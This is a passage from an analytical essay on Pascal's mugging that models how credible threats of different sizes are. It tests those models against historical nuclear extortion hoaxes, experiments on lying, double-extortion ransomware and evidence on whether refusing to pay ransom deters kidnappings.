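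A criminal group with a record is easier to assess. Suppose a gang has burned down half of the shops whose owners refused to pay, and none of those whose owners paid. An owner whose shop is worth $100,000 has an expected loss of $50,000 if she refuses. The gang can extract far more from her than a mugger can from a sceptical victim, but no more than $50,000, however it words the threat. Its history of arson would hardly support a threat to destroy the city, so she should believe that threat little more than if a stranger had made it.

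Other governments have little doubt that a nuclear-armed state can carry out its threats, because they can watch its tests and count its missiles. They doubt whether it would, since the victim or an ally may strike back, and this doubt grows with the size of the threat. A government may well close a border over a trade dispute, but few people would believe it if it threatened a nuclear attack over one.

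When an engineer with nothing to gain reports that a dam may fail, her willingness to cause harm is irrelevant, because she isn't going to cause the flood. The number of people who live below the dam limits the stakes, and anyone can count them. A larger figure isn't evidence that she is lying, though it may be evidence of a mistake. If she reports that 40 million people live in a valley with one small town, she has probably made an error.

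### How quickly large threats become rare

The analysis below has no source in the literature. It extends the earlier model of capable senders and bluffers to threats of any size. As in that model, a share q of senders are capable. π(m) is the probability that a capable sender's threat has size m. The result depends on how quickly π(m) falls as m rises, called the tail behavior of the distribution.

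If π(m) falls fast enough, the mean of m is finite, as it was in the three-claim model. The agent then pays nobody in equilibrium, roughly as long as q times the mean is below the cost of compliance, c. With a mean of 1,000 and c at 5, q has to be below about 0.5 per cent.

Suppose that a capable sender threatens two people half the time, four a quarter of the time, and in general 2^k people with probability 2^-k. Then m × π(m) is 1 for every size, so each size adds 1 to the mean, which is therefore infinite. Let q be one in a million. If all the bluffers threaten the same number of people, the expected stakes after that claim are at most about one millionth of a person, however large the number, and the agent refuses.

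But the bluffers can spread out. If they divide themselves evenly among n different sizes, all of them large, about 1/n of all senders are bluffing at each size. The expected stakes after each claim are then about

0.000001 / (1/n) = n/1,000,000

With more than five million sizes, this exceeds 5 and the agent pays for all of them. The largest number has about 1.5 million digits, but "two to the power of five million" is easy to say. The bluffers don't need to coordinate. If too many of them choose one size, the agent stops paying for it and some of them move to another. There are infinitely many sizes and too few bluffers to make every size not worth paying for, so in equilibrium the agent pays everyone who threatens more than 5.

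If π(m) falls more slowly still, m × π(m) has no upper limit, and the bluffers can all make the same claim and still be paid. Complexity-based priors behave this way. Suppose that under such a prior, one capable sender in a trillion threatens 10^100 people. Even if every bluffer claims that number, the expected stakes after the claim are about 10^-6 × 10^-12 × 10^100, or 10^82, so the agent pays them all.

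De Blanc's first theorem does not fit the flat tail, because its proof can be extended to show that, for any number, infinitely many terms in the agent's sum exceed it in size. The proof as written shows only that infinitely many terms have a size of at least 1, but it still works if its computable bound is multiplied by a billion or any other number, which raises the minimum size by the same factor.

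| Tail | All bluffers name one number | Bluffers spread out | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite mean | Agent refuses if q is small enough | Agent refuses if q is small enough | Three-claim model, ceiling on utility |
| Infinite mean, m × π(m) bounded | Agent refuses if q is small enough | Agent pays | Laplace's urn, leverage penalty alone |
| m × π(m) unbounded | Agent pays | Agent pays | Complexity-based priors |

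Much of the disagreement arises because the views assume different tails. Those who conclude that the agent should pay usually assume a growing tail. Bostrom's Pascal has an extreme version, because he gives every promise the same probability. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal is more careful and has a flat tail. For him, no single promise is worth his wallet, so their mugger needs a Boss whose colleagues make offers of every size.

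Among built-in limits, a ceiling on utility makes the mean finite directly, while a probability cut-off does so by removing all but a limited number of sizes. A leverage penalty alone leaves a flat tail, so Yudkowsky added a penalty for complexity.

Laplace's tail is also flat, so the value of the promise in his urn levels off only because he assumes that liars concentrate their claims on the highest ticket. The game theorists' result that nobody gets paid requires a finite mean. The case for a policy of refusing threats also requires one if it rests on the money saved, because no saving can make up for an infinite expected loss.

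### What could keep the mean finite

The most obvious reason to expect a finite mean comes from physics. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* that there is an upper limit to the value any decision can affect, unless current physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. The speed of light keeps the reachable universe finite, and anyone who can be helped or harmed has to be physically made of something. All the mass around the Milky Way could make 4 × 10^40 people weighing 70 kilograms each. The space humanity could reach in 100,000 years could store at most 10^134 bits, enough to write out a number with about 3 × 10^133 digits. A tower of five threes already has more digits than that, and the mugger's 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

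How much a ceiling protects the agent depends on the tail below it. With the flat tail described earlier, a ceiling of 4 × 10^40 leaves about 135 sizes, each adding 1 to the mean. The agent can then refuse everyone as long as fewer than about one sender in 27 is capable. The agent is much more exposed if the tail grows, as it seems to for some of the worst things that have happened to people.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts since AD 1, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Among the larger ones, conflicts with ten times as many deaths are only about 4.6 times rarer, so size times probability keeps growing and the mean looks infinite. The mean still looked infinite in more than 99 per cent of the samples they made by randomly removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts.

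But no war can kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb recalculated the mean with a limit of 7.2 billion, the world's population in 2015. After scaling past conflicts to that population, they found a mean of about 37 million deaths for conflicts that killed more than 145,000, roughly twice the average of the recorded figures. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) treats pandemics the same way, since their death tolls also appear to have an infinite mean that only the size of the world's population rules out.

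The record of past harms therefore justifies a finite mean only if it is combined with a physical limit. No conflict in the data killed more than 19 per cent of the people then alive, but Cirillo and Taleb warn that modern technology could kill everyone. A finite mean may also be very large. Suppose capable senders' threats were distributed like these conflicts, and again count a life as a dollar. An agent that loses $5 by complying could then refuse everyone only if fewer than about one sender in 7.4 million was capable. It is easy to believe that so few strangers in alleys are capable, but not that so few governments are. If the same curve continued up to 4 × 10^40 people, which no data support, the mean would be about 10^19 and the share of capable senders would have to be below about one in 2 × 10^18.

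A mugger with powers from outside the Matrix will say that none of these limits applies to him. Sandberg and Manheim consider only a single universe that obeys known physics, and they accept that one can reasonably assign a very small probability to physics that allows infinities. They point out that new theories usually build on old ones, and that physicists have more often found stricter limits than looser ones. A contributor to *The upper limit of value*, an online discussion of their argument, objects that any such probability makes the expected value infinite again. The contributor puts the chance that physics is wrong about finitude above 0.1 per cent, which seems too high to ignore in the way one might ignore a mugger.

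The objection holds in the model. Suppose an agent is 99.9 per cent sure that there is a ceiling and otherwise expects the flat tail. Bluffers now need five billion sizes instead of five million, but they don't run out of sizes. If the tail is growing, they only need to name a larger number. An agent can therefore get a finite mean from physics only if it is certain of the ceiling or gives violations of it probabilities that fall quickly with their size. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* calls extreme confidence that a mugger is lying or mistaken "dogmatic", and describes it as the most promising way to justify refusing him. The post acknowledges that such an agent would still take some long shots and that evidence might change the agent's mind.

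The agent needs much less dogmatism when the claimed stakes are astronomical but far below a googolplex. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky says he would put the chance that a random person runs the simulation below one in 10^18, so he isn't troubled by Bostrom's mugger, who offers 10^18 days. Even an offer to save 10^100 lives might fail, because a full description of the mugger's universe, its laws and his state of mind could easily take more than 332 bits, which would give the story a prior probability below 10^-100. This penalty could cancel a googolplex of lives only if the description were about a googol bits long, which nobody could claim.

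The agent's values could also make the mean utility finite without a ceiling. De Blanc gives the example of an agent whose utility for a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This utility has no upper limit, but as the program gets longer, the sequence's probability falls much faster than its utility rises. Such an agent wouldn't be swayed by a huge number with a short description, and it would care how many people the mugger killed only insofar as the killings made its perceptions more complicated.

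Why would someone who could kill 3^^^^3 people want five dollars? Muggers in the literature give various reasons. Bostrom's mugger says that livres are valuable in the Seventh Dimension and will help its orphans. The one in *Pascal's Muggle* wants a video of the event for a decision theory conference. A reader of Yudkowsky's original post suggested that the mugger might be threatening people just to test them.

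These excuses are feeble, but an agent can't be certain that they are all false. Someone who wants a video for a conference wants it whether he can kill a thousand people or 3^^^^3, so doubting his motive lowers q without changing the tail. A lower q may be enough if the mean is finite, but not if the tail is growing.

The argument would be stronger if senders became less willing to carry out threats as the threats grew, as a state that fears retaliation does. But nobody can retaliate against a being outside the simulation, so the agent has no similar reason to think that such a sender would hold back from the largest harms.

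### Evidence that should lift a limit

An agent that is confident about what a sender can do should still be able to change its mind. Suppose a caller says that he controls the gates of a dam above a town of 40,000 people and will flood it unless he gets $5. The agent gives this a probability of one in a million, so the expected stakes are 0.04 and it refuses. The caller then says that a gate will open at noon, and it does. Someone who controlled the gates would manage this nine times in ten, whereas a fraud might make such a prediction come true one time in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is 9,000, so

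posterior odds = 1/1,000,000 × 9,000 = 0.009

or about 1 to 111. The expected stakes rise to about 357, and paying is worthwhile if the agent has no better way to protect the town.

The figure of one in 10,000 may be too low, because a caller who had seen the operators' timetable could have predicted the opening without controlling anything. If one fraud in a hundred has the timetable, the likelihood ratio is only about 90 and the expected stakes are about 3.6, so the agent should refuse. A second opening from the same timetable would add nothing. The agent would learn much more by choosing a gate and a time itself and asking the caller to open that gate then.

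Even a convincing demonstration is evidence only of the power it demonstrates. Opening the gate shows that the caller may be able to flood the town, but it is almost no evidence that he could flood a continent. When the mugger in *Pascal's Muggle* opens the sky, the display is about as likely whether he can save a thousand people or a googolplex. In the model, evidence like this raises q and leaves π(m) unchanged. If the mean is finite, the agent may start paying, but the expected harm from a sender is still at most the new q times the mean.

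The agent is worse off if it was relying on physics for its finite mean. Someone who sees the sky open has good reason to doubt known physics, and with it the ceiling of 4 × 10^40 people. The evidence therefore weakens the agent's protection just when a capable sender may have arrived. At the other extreme, an agent can set its prior so low that no evidence could raise it enough. Yudkowsky estimates, very generously, that a century of sensory data couldn't have a likelihood ratio above 10 to the power of 10^26. A ratio that large would easily overcome a prior of 10^-100, but it makes no practical difference to a prior of one in 3^^^3.

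A sender can also set himself apart by giving up something that an ordinary bluffer would keep. If he burns $1,000 before asking for $5, he clearly isn't doing it for the $5. But a prankster, a deluded man, or a fraud who plans to ask for much more next week might do the same without having any magical powers. A sacrifice is good evidence of capacity only if it would be too great a loss for people who lack that capacity.

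The best evidence comes from sources independent of the sender. The agent can telephone the dam's control room or send its own engineer to inspect the gates, and the caller can't change the findings by naming a bigger number. If it costs $1 to find out whether a $5 demand is a bluff, even an agent that would otherwise pay should often check first, provided there is time.

### A mugger with public facts

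In Balfour's *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint and hands Pascal printed excerpts from Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead on the future of humanity. Pascal suspects that the mugger invented them, but he looks online and finds that they are genuine. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at any time, that leaves room for ten quadrillion lives.

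Pascal has only the mugger's word for the rest of the story. A secret organisation is about to release an airborne disease that could make the Earth's surface uninhabitable within two years. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and no one else is close to a vaccine for this disease. But the brewery has fallen behind on its electricity bills and needs another £2 to finish the work. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. If the plague is real, he gives the brewery story a probability of one in a million. He asks, "why don't you buy the pint?", and the mugger says he left his wallet at home.

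One quadrillionth of ten quadrillion lives is ten lives. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 per cent chance of dying out later anyway, which reduces the figure to 0.1 lives. The mugger counts a life as about 20,000 days and replies that 0.1 lives is still worth 200 days (the correct figure is 2,000), and Pascal buys the pint.

Ten quadrillion lives is well within Sandberg and Manheim's limits, so the problem here doesn't come from a heavy tail. The smaller limit that keeps the mean of pandemic deaths finite doesn't help Pascal, because the mugger counts people who haven't been born, and his figure is more than a million times the number that any disease could kill today. If a life is worth £2 million, a £2 pint is worth a millionth of a life, and Pascal should buy it unless the probability that it saves humanity is below 10^-22. Pascal's own estimate of that probability is ten million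 times higher than this threshold.

Distrust of the mugger is a reason to doubt the plague and the brewery, but not the ten quadrillion lives. If Pascal ignores everything the man has said about this particular pint, he is left with the chance that any small purchase would save humanity. Suppose that people make a trillion small purchases a year. If each had one chance in a quadrillion of preventing extinction, one would do so about every thousand years, which seems far too often. At one chance in 10^21, it would happen about once in a billion years, but that chance is still ten times the threshold for buying the pint. Pascal's estimate of a 99 per cent chance of later extinction would raise the threshold to 10^-20 and let him refuse. His decision would then depend on factors of ten or a hundred in quantities that nobody can estimate so closely.

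If Pascal wants to prevent extinction, he should compare buying the £2 pint with donating £2 to an established vaccine laboratory, which would surely do more good. The victim in *Pascal's Muggle* makes a similar comparison when the mugger offers him one expected life for $5, and he finds it a worse deal than giving to charities that work to reduce the risk of extinction. Yudkowsky also complains there that people call any high-stakes appeal a Pascal's mugging, even though large stakes don't imply a small probability. He thinks people alive this early in history should find plenty of reasonably likely ways to affect the future. If he is right, Pascal can keep maximising expected utility and still refuse to buy the pint. A sender who can name any number could still promise more expected good than the laboratory, but Balfour's mugger is limited to the figures in his printouts.

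As Pascal leaves, the mugger warns him that the future of humanity will keep mugging him for the rest of his life. The mugger's example is a choice between two grocery shops. On the way to one, Pascal would pass an important diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty that would make nuclear war less likely. Pascal answers that this shop has pale blue packaging and the other has bright orange. Orange makes people slightly more aggressive, he says, so helping the blue shop stay in business might keep some future leader calm. He proposes to treat the two risks as equal and shop where he likes. The mugger replies that a story on each side doesn't make the probabilities equal, and that even the smallest difference between them is enough to decide the matter.

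Pascal can't settle this by asking about the sender's capacity, will or honesty, because he could have thought of the envoy himself. A policy of ignoring such stories wouldn't deter anything either, since envoys don't choose their routes according to how Pascal reacts to risk. He can reasonably say that he doesn't know which shop is safer and that working it out would take more time than it is worth. But if he did find a small difference, his rule would require him to act on it, and he would have to change the rule to avoid that.

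## What real threats and experiments on lying show

How an agent should treat a mugger depends partly on how muggers behave. Laplace assumed that liars favour the highest claim, game theorists assume that bluffers say whatever will get the agent to pay, and advocates of refusal assume that fewer people will threaten an agent known to refuse. Nobody has data on muggers who claim power over 3^^^^3 lives, but records of real extortion and experiments on small lies test these assumptions at a much smaller scale.

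### Nuclear threats against American cities

The nearest real counterpart to the mugging is a letter from someone who claims to have hidden a nuclear bomb and wants money. In May 1974 the FBI received one that threatened Boston and demanded $200,000. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), the scientists sent to search landed at a different airport from their equipment and had no power drills to install radiation detectors in their rented vans. The threat was a hoax, but it led the government to create the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST), which drew scientists from the weapons laboratories to assess such threats and search for devices.

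Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, reports that NEST evaluated more than 100 nuclear extortion threats and incidents in those years and sent people out for only a dozen. The Federation of American Scientists puts the number of threats listed in the book at 103. *Secret Unit*, a Los Angeles Times article from the mid-1980s, says that the FBI had by then investigated more than 70 threats and that NEST had responded to 20, all but one of them hoaxes. The two counts of NEST's work conflict unless "responded" includes cases in which nobody travelled.

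The exception was a 1979 theft from a General Electric nuclear plant in North Carolina. The plant's manager found a letter outside his office with a vial of an unknown substance. The writer said he had taken more than 66 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and would send vials to the press and to anti-nuclear groups unless he received $100,000. The plant confirmed that the uranium was missing. The FBI arrested an employee, who led them to the cans in a nearby field. He was threatening to embarrass the company. He didn't claim to have a bomb, and low-enriched uranium can't be used as it is to make one.

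| Year | Target | Claim | Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Boston | Hidden nuclear bomb | $200,000 | Hoax |
| 1975 | New York | Hidden nuclear bomb | $30 million | Nobody came for the ransom |
| 1975 | Union Oil, Los Angeles | Hidden 20-kiloton nuclear bomb | $100,000 | Hoax, sender caught |
| 1979 | General Electric, North Carolina | Stolen uranium | $100,000 | True, sender caught |
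| 1980 | Harvey's casino, Lake Tahoe | Bomb that nobody could disarm | $3 million | True, bomb wrecked much of the building |

The casino bomb contained nearly half a ton of dynamite and no nuclear material. It went off when technicians tried to disable it, as the note had warned. In both true cases, the sender claimed far less than a nuclear explosion and left something that investigators could examine, whereas the people who claimed to have nuclear bombs sent only paper. That fits the idea that credibility falls with size, but these five cases are the ones that people thought worth writing about, and we can't tell from them how quickly it falls. The demands didn't track the claimed harm. The man with the dynamite wanted 30 times as much as the one who claimed to have a 20-kiloton bomb.

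The hoaxers also didn't claim the largest harm they could. Twenty kilotons is roughly the size of the bombs dropped on Japan, and the sender could just as easily have written "20 megatons". Americans had been making bomb threats since at least the 19th century, but Gizmodo reports that they began to claim nuclear material only in the 1970s. By then scientists had concluded that terrorists could in theory build a bomb if they had the material. This suggests that bluffers make larger claims when people are ready to believe them, more like the game theorists' bluffer than one who always names the highest number.

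The government needed more than a rule about size to decide which threats to take seriously. The Black Vault, an archive of declassified documents, describes a project begun in 1977 in which the weapons laboratories, the RAND Corporation and the Syracuse Research Corporation developed a way to assess threat messages. Physicists judged whether the writer understood the technology. The New York letter came with a drawing by someone with, in one later description, "more than a passing acquaintance with nuclear physics", so the FBI left a dummy ransom at the drop site. But knowing how a bomb works is weak evidence of having one, because getting the material is the hard part.

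Other assessors looked at the writer's language and likely behaviour. In the uranium case, the psycholinguist Murray Miron, working in parallel with NEST's scientists, helped build a profile of a man who had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. Both guesses were right. Handwriting gave away an earlier hoaxer, who was 14, according to Cameron Reed. The strongest evidence about whether the writers had the means to carry out their threats came from outside the letters. The plant could check its stocks, and in Los Angeles 40 NEST members searched Union Oil's properties for three days and found nothing.

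Even after 100 hoaxes in a row, a few per cent of senders could still have real bombs. If the share were 3 per cent and each threat were independent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no real bomb in 100 threats. The hoaxes are therefore evidence against shares much above 3 per cent, but we can't use them to tell whether the share is one in a thousand or one in a million. If it is one in a thousand, a threat to kill 100,000 people puts an expected 100 lives at risk. That is a good reason to send a search team, even for an agent that thinks the letter is almost certainly a hoax. It is a weaker reason to pay, because a search can find the bomb and a payment may not stop it.

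Jenkins (1976), in *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue*, gave a reason to expect real threats to be rarer the larger they are. He argued that mass casualties would not serve terrorists' goals and might alienate the public, so he thought a nuclear explosion was one of the least likely terrorist threats and hoaxes were more likely. His argument depended on what terrorists wanted at the time rather than on what they could do. The attacks of September 11, 2001 showed that some later groups wanted mass casualties.

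Threats by states are harder to score. Perkovich (2026) mentions a Voice of America count of 135 Russian "nuclear threats" between February 2022 and December 2024, though he argues for more useful terms than "nuclear threats". Russia used no nuclear weapon in that period. This doesn't mean Russia bluffed 135 times, because some of the statements may not have been threats, and others may have worked.

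### How far people lie when nobody can check

Records of extortion seldom show what the sender would have said if he had been telling the truth. Economists can avoid this problem by giving people a random number and paying them according to the number they report, as Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) did in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*. Participants who lied reported the highest number more often than any other, as Laplace would have expected, but some inflated their number without reporting the highest.

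Partial lies, in which participants overstated their number but didn't claim the highest one, were more common when the experimenters couldn't find out what number a participant had drawn. If nobody can check, a modest lie lets the liar pass for honest, whereas claiming the highest number looks suspicious. Partial lying also increased when the highest number became less likely to come up.

So liars do avoid improbable claims to some extent. Whether such claims stay credible depends on how many liars avoid them. Suppose 1,000 people each draw a number from 1 to 10, with all ten equally likely, and everyone who draws a 10 says so. If 120 others falsely report a 10, a report of 10 is true 100 times in 220, or about 45 per cent of the time. Now suppose only ten of the 1,000 people draw a 10, and half of the liars switch to lower numbers. A report of 10 is then true ten times in 70, or about 14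 per cent of the time. It would be as credible as before only if all but 12 of the 120 liars switched.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the experiment adds to Laplace's calculation. He fixed the liar's preference for the highest ticket at one half, however many tickets were in the urn. Real liars seem to care how improbable the ticket is, so the credibility of the largest claim probably falls more slowly than he assumed as the number of tickets grows. The experiment can't show whether this continues at numbers like the mugger's. Its participants were also paid what they reported whether or not anyone believed them, so their only worry was how they looked, while a mugger who isn't believed gets nothing.

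People lie less than they would if they cared only about money. In *Preferences for Truth-Telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries could gain money by lying. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of that gain. Raising the maximum payment from a few cents to $50 made little difference. The economists concluded from further experiments that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest.

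An agent shouldn't infer from these experiments that a mugger is probably honest. The experimenters gave participants an opportunity to lie, whereas a mugger chooses to threaten people. If most people would never threaten anyone for money, the few who do may be the ones who don't mind lying. The finding about payments also doesn't show whether people are more or less likely to lie when making larger claims, because it concerns what the liar gains, and a mugger gains the same amount whatever he claims.

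In these studies, nobody had to decide whether to believe the report. *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) added a receiver who did, in a test of Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. As the theory predicts, messages conveyed less information when the sender's and receiver's interests were further apart. But senders told more of the truth, and receivers relied on the messages more, than in even the theory's most informative equilibrium.

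Those receivers had good reason to trust the messages, which did contain extra information, and average earnings were close to the theory's prediction. But someone who has learned to trust messages from ordinary people will trust a professional fraud too much, so the fraud benefits from other people's honesty.

### Claims to have stolen data

Ransomware attackers face a choice similar to the bluffer's. They encrypt a victim's files and demand money for the key. In a double extortion attack, they also claim to have copied the files and threaten to publish them. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a signalling game in which attackers try to inflate the ransom by claiming to have taken data, and the victim must respond to signals that are often deceptive.

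A victim should normally know what data has left its network, but it may not if its monitoring wasn't set up properly. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright point out in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* that the attacker also lacks information, because he finds it hard to tell how valuable the files are. They cite evidence that victims are more willing to pay, and pay more, when attackers steal data as well as encrypting it, depending on what the data is worth.

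Suppose a company would pay $100,000 to recover its files, and publication would cost it another $400,000. If every attacker claims to have the data and one in four does, the claim adds $100,000 to the expected loss. The company should then pay up to $200,000, assuming that payment reliably prevents both harms. If it believed every claim, it would pay up to $500,000. If its records showed that no data had left, the claim would add nothing. A bluffer can therefore extract money even from a victim who knows the odds, as in the three-claim model when capable senders were common. The mugger lacks this advantage because no one is known to have the powers he claims.

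The attackers in this example have also proved part of their capacity by locking the files, which makes their further claim much easier to believe than one in a stranger's letter. But the claim is still about one company's data, and the company can work out the most damage it could suffer without asking the attackers.

The amount extortionists demand depends on the victim. Pepijn Hack, an analyst at the security firm Fox-IT, studied more than 700 ransom negotiations from 2019 and 2020 and found that attackers knew before negotiations began how much the victim would pay. The data are several years old, but they support the assumption that a practised extortionist can estimate his victim's threshold. He seems to use that estimate to set his price, whereas the mugger uses it to choose how many people to threaten.

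Paying for a promise to delete data has the same weakness as handing Bostrom's mugger a wallet. The victim can't verify that no copies remain, and the attacker can come back. ThaiCERT's *Ransomware Scam Group Claims It Can Help Delete Stolen Data* (August 2026) describes Ransom Busters, a group that emails organisations that have already been attacked. For $20,000 to $60,000, it offers to break into the attackers' servers and help delete the stolen files. Researchers think the group is probably run by the attackers or people connected with them. If so, the offer is a second demand from much the same source.

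### Whether refusing ransom prevents kidnappings

Kidnapping provides the most direct evidence about refusing threats, because governments have followed different policies for decades. In March 1973, members of the terrorist group Black September took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. Answering a reporter's question at a press conference, President Nixon said that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard the news and killed both men and a Belgian official within hours. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, explains that Nixon's answer became general policy.

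The number of kidnappings didn't noticeably fall afterwards. The database that Jenkins uses lists 356 Americans kidnapped by terrorists and others between 1970 and 2016, including 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, even though data for 1993 are missing. Over the whole period, it lists 149 British, 143 French and 108 German citizens. The United States and Britain have the clearest policies of refusal, while France and Germany have a reputation for paying, so if refusal simply deterred kidnappers, we would expect the opposite order.

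These totals aren't adjusted for how many people from each country were at risk of being kidnapped. A country with 10,000 citizens in a dangerous region, 20 of whom are kidnapped, has safer citizens than a country with 2,000 there, ten of whom are kidnapped. Nobody has good figures for the number of people exposed. French citizens may be kidnapped more often in North Africa simply because more of them live and work there.

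In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) estimate how kidnappers' past successes affect later kidnappings, using a statistical model that allows the rate of kidnapping to shift at certain dates. They found that successful negotiations by terrorists encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings for 2001 to 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 per cent more for 1978 to 2013. On this view, refusal may keep kidnappings lower than they would otherwise be, even though the totals never fell.

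However, the countries that refuse and the countries that pay are less different than their reputations suggest. Jenkins reports how often someone made a concession in each group's cases:

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries said to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

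Before 2001, kidnappers of Americans won concessions more often than kidnappers of people from the countries said to pay. Other governments released prisoners to free American hostages, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to try to free hostages in Lebanon. The US government also didn't stop families and companies from paying. A kidnapper might reasonably have concluded that the United States would usually not follow its policy of refusing concessions. Even after 2001, kidnappers succeeded about one time in ten against one group of countries and about one time in four against the other, so the data provide little evidence about a victim that never pays.

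Other researchers find no sign that kidnappers choose victims by nationality. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* counts 225 American, 148 Italian, 143 French and 137 British hostages since 2001, and finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. It attributes most kidnappings to instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen. A 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, which Jenkins discusses, reaches a similar conclusion about jihadist groups. Kidnappers often seize whoever they can and learn the person's nationality later. START's *Concessions to VEOs do not increase VEO attacks* (2012), a review of work on violent extremist organisations, calls the evidence on whether concessions lead to more attacks inconclusive.

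Refusal is much more clearly associated with what happens to the hostages. According to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but only one in four Americans and one in three Britons. Loertscher and Milton found that such groups killed 47 per cent of their American hostages and 12 per cent of their other Western hostages.

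For a rough comparison of the two policies, suppose refusing leads to 100 kidnappings and paying leads to 187, the top of Brandt and his colleagues' range. At the death rates for Americans and other Westerners, 47 hostages die under refusal and about 22 under payment. Refusing saves hostages' lives overall only if fewer than about 22 per cent of those taken under that policy are killed. So even if refusal prevents nearly half of all kidnappings, as the higher estimate implies, more hostages may still die under it.

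That comparison probably makes refusal look worse than it is. Jihadists had reasons to kill Americans whatever Washington's ransom policy was, and Jenkins notes that they killed 32 per cent of their British hostages, while other kidnappers killed 6 per cent. The calculation also leaves out the weapons that ransoms buy. How much this matters varies between groups. Jenkins describes ransom as a principal source of money for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen, whereas New America estimates that it made up no more than 4 per cent of ISIS's income in 2014.

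The evidence that giving in encourages kidnappers is stronger than the evidence that refusing discourages them. In September 1969 guerrillas in Brazil kidnapped the American ambassador and obtained the release of 15 prisoners. The government released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador the following June, and 70 for the Swiss ambassador, who was abducted that December. In Argentina companies paid to recover their executives, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Someone who learns that a victim will give in to threats comes back and asks for more, as early readers of Yudkowsky's post expected the mugger to do.

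Argentina's government refused to make concessions, and the guerrillas responded by targeting executives instead of officials. An agent that refuses may therefore protect itself but shift the threats to other people, and a study that counts only threats against the refuser will miss this.

Successful kidnappings also attract bluffers. While extremists in Lebanon held Western hostages in the 1980s, con men approached the churches that were trying to free them and claimed to be in touch with the kidnappers. One pair persuaded the Church of England to make a down payment. Elsewhere, criminal gangs have pretended to be terrorists to increase their leverage. These bluffers relied on the credibility of people who had already shown that they could do harm, rather than claiming an extraordinary power of their own.

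A policy of refusal can deter only senders who want what the victim is refusing to give. Some kidnappers don't care if they are refused, or even want to be. They may be after publicity, a shield against bombing, or an excuse to kill a hostage and blame the government. Uruguay's government refused to bargain with the Tupamaros, a guerrilla group, but the kidnappings continued. Many of them were for publicity and involved no demands.

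By the mid-1970s kidnappings had declined in Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, although the three governments had treated demands differently. Jenkins thinks this was mainly because the authorities had suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally. Brandt and colleagues find that casualties among terrorists generally did not curb kidnappings, and attribute this to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because killing members of a group may not have the same effect as catching them.

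In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, often with help from the FBI, yet kidnapping for ransom is uncommon because kidnappers are very likely to be caught and severely punished. So a victim can sometimes pay without encouraging other criminals, if someone pursues the one who was paid. This would work against a mugger who lies about having powers from outside the Matrix, but the police couldn't arrest one who really had them.
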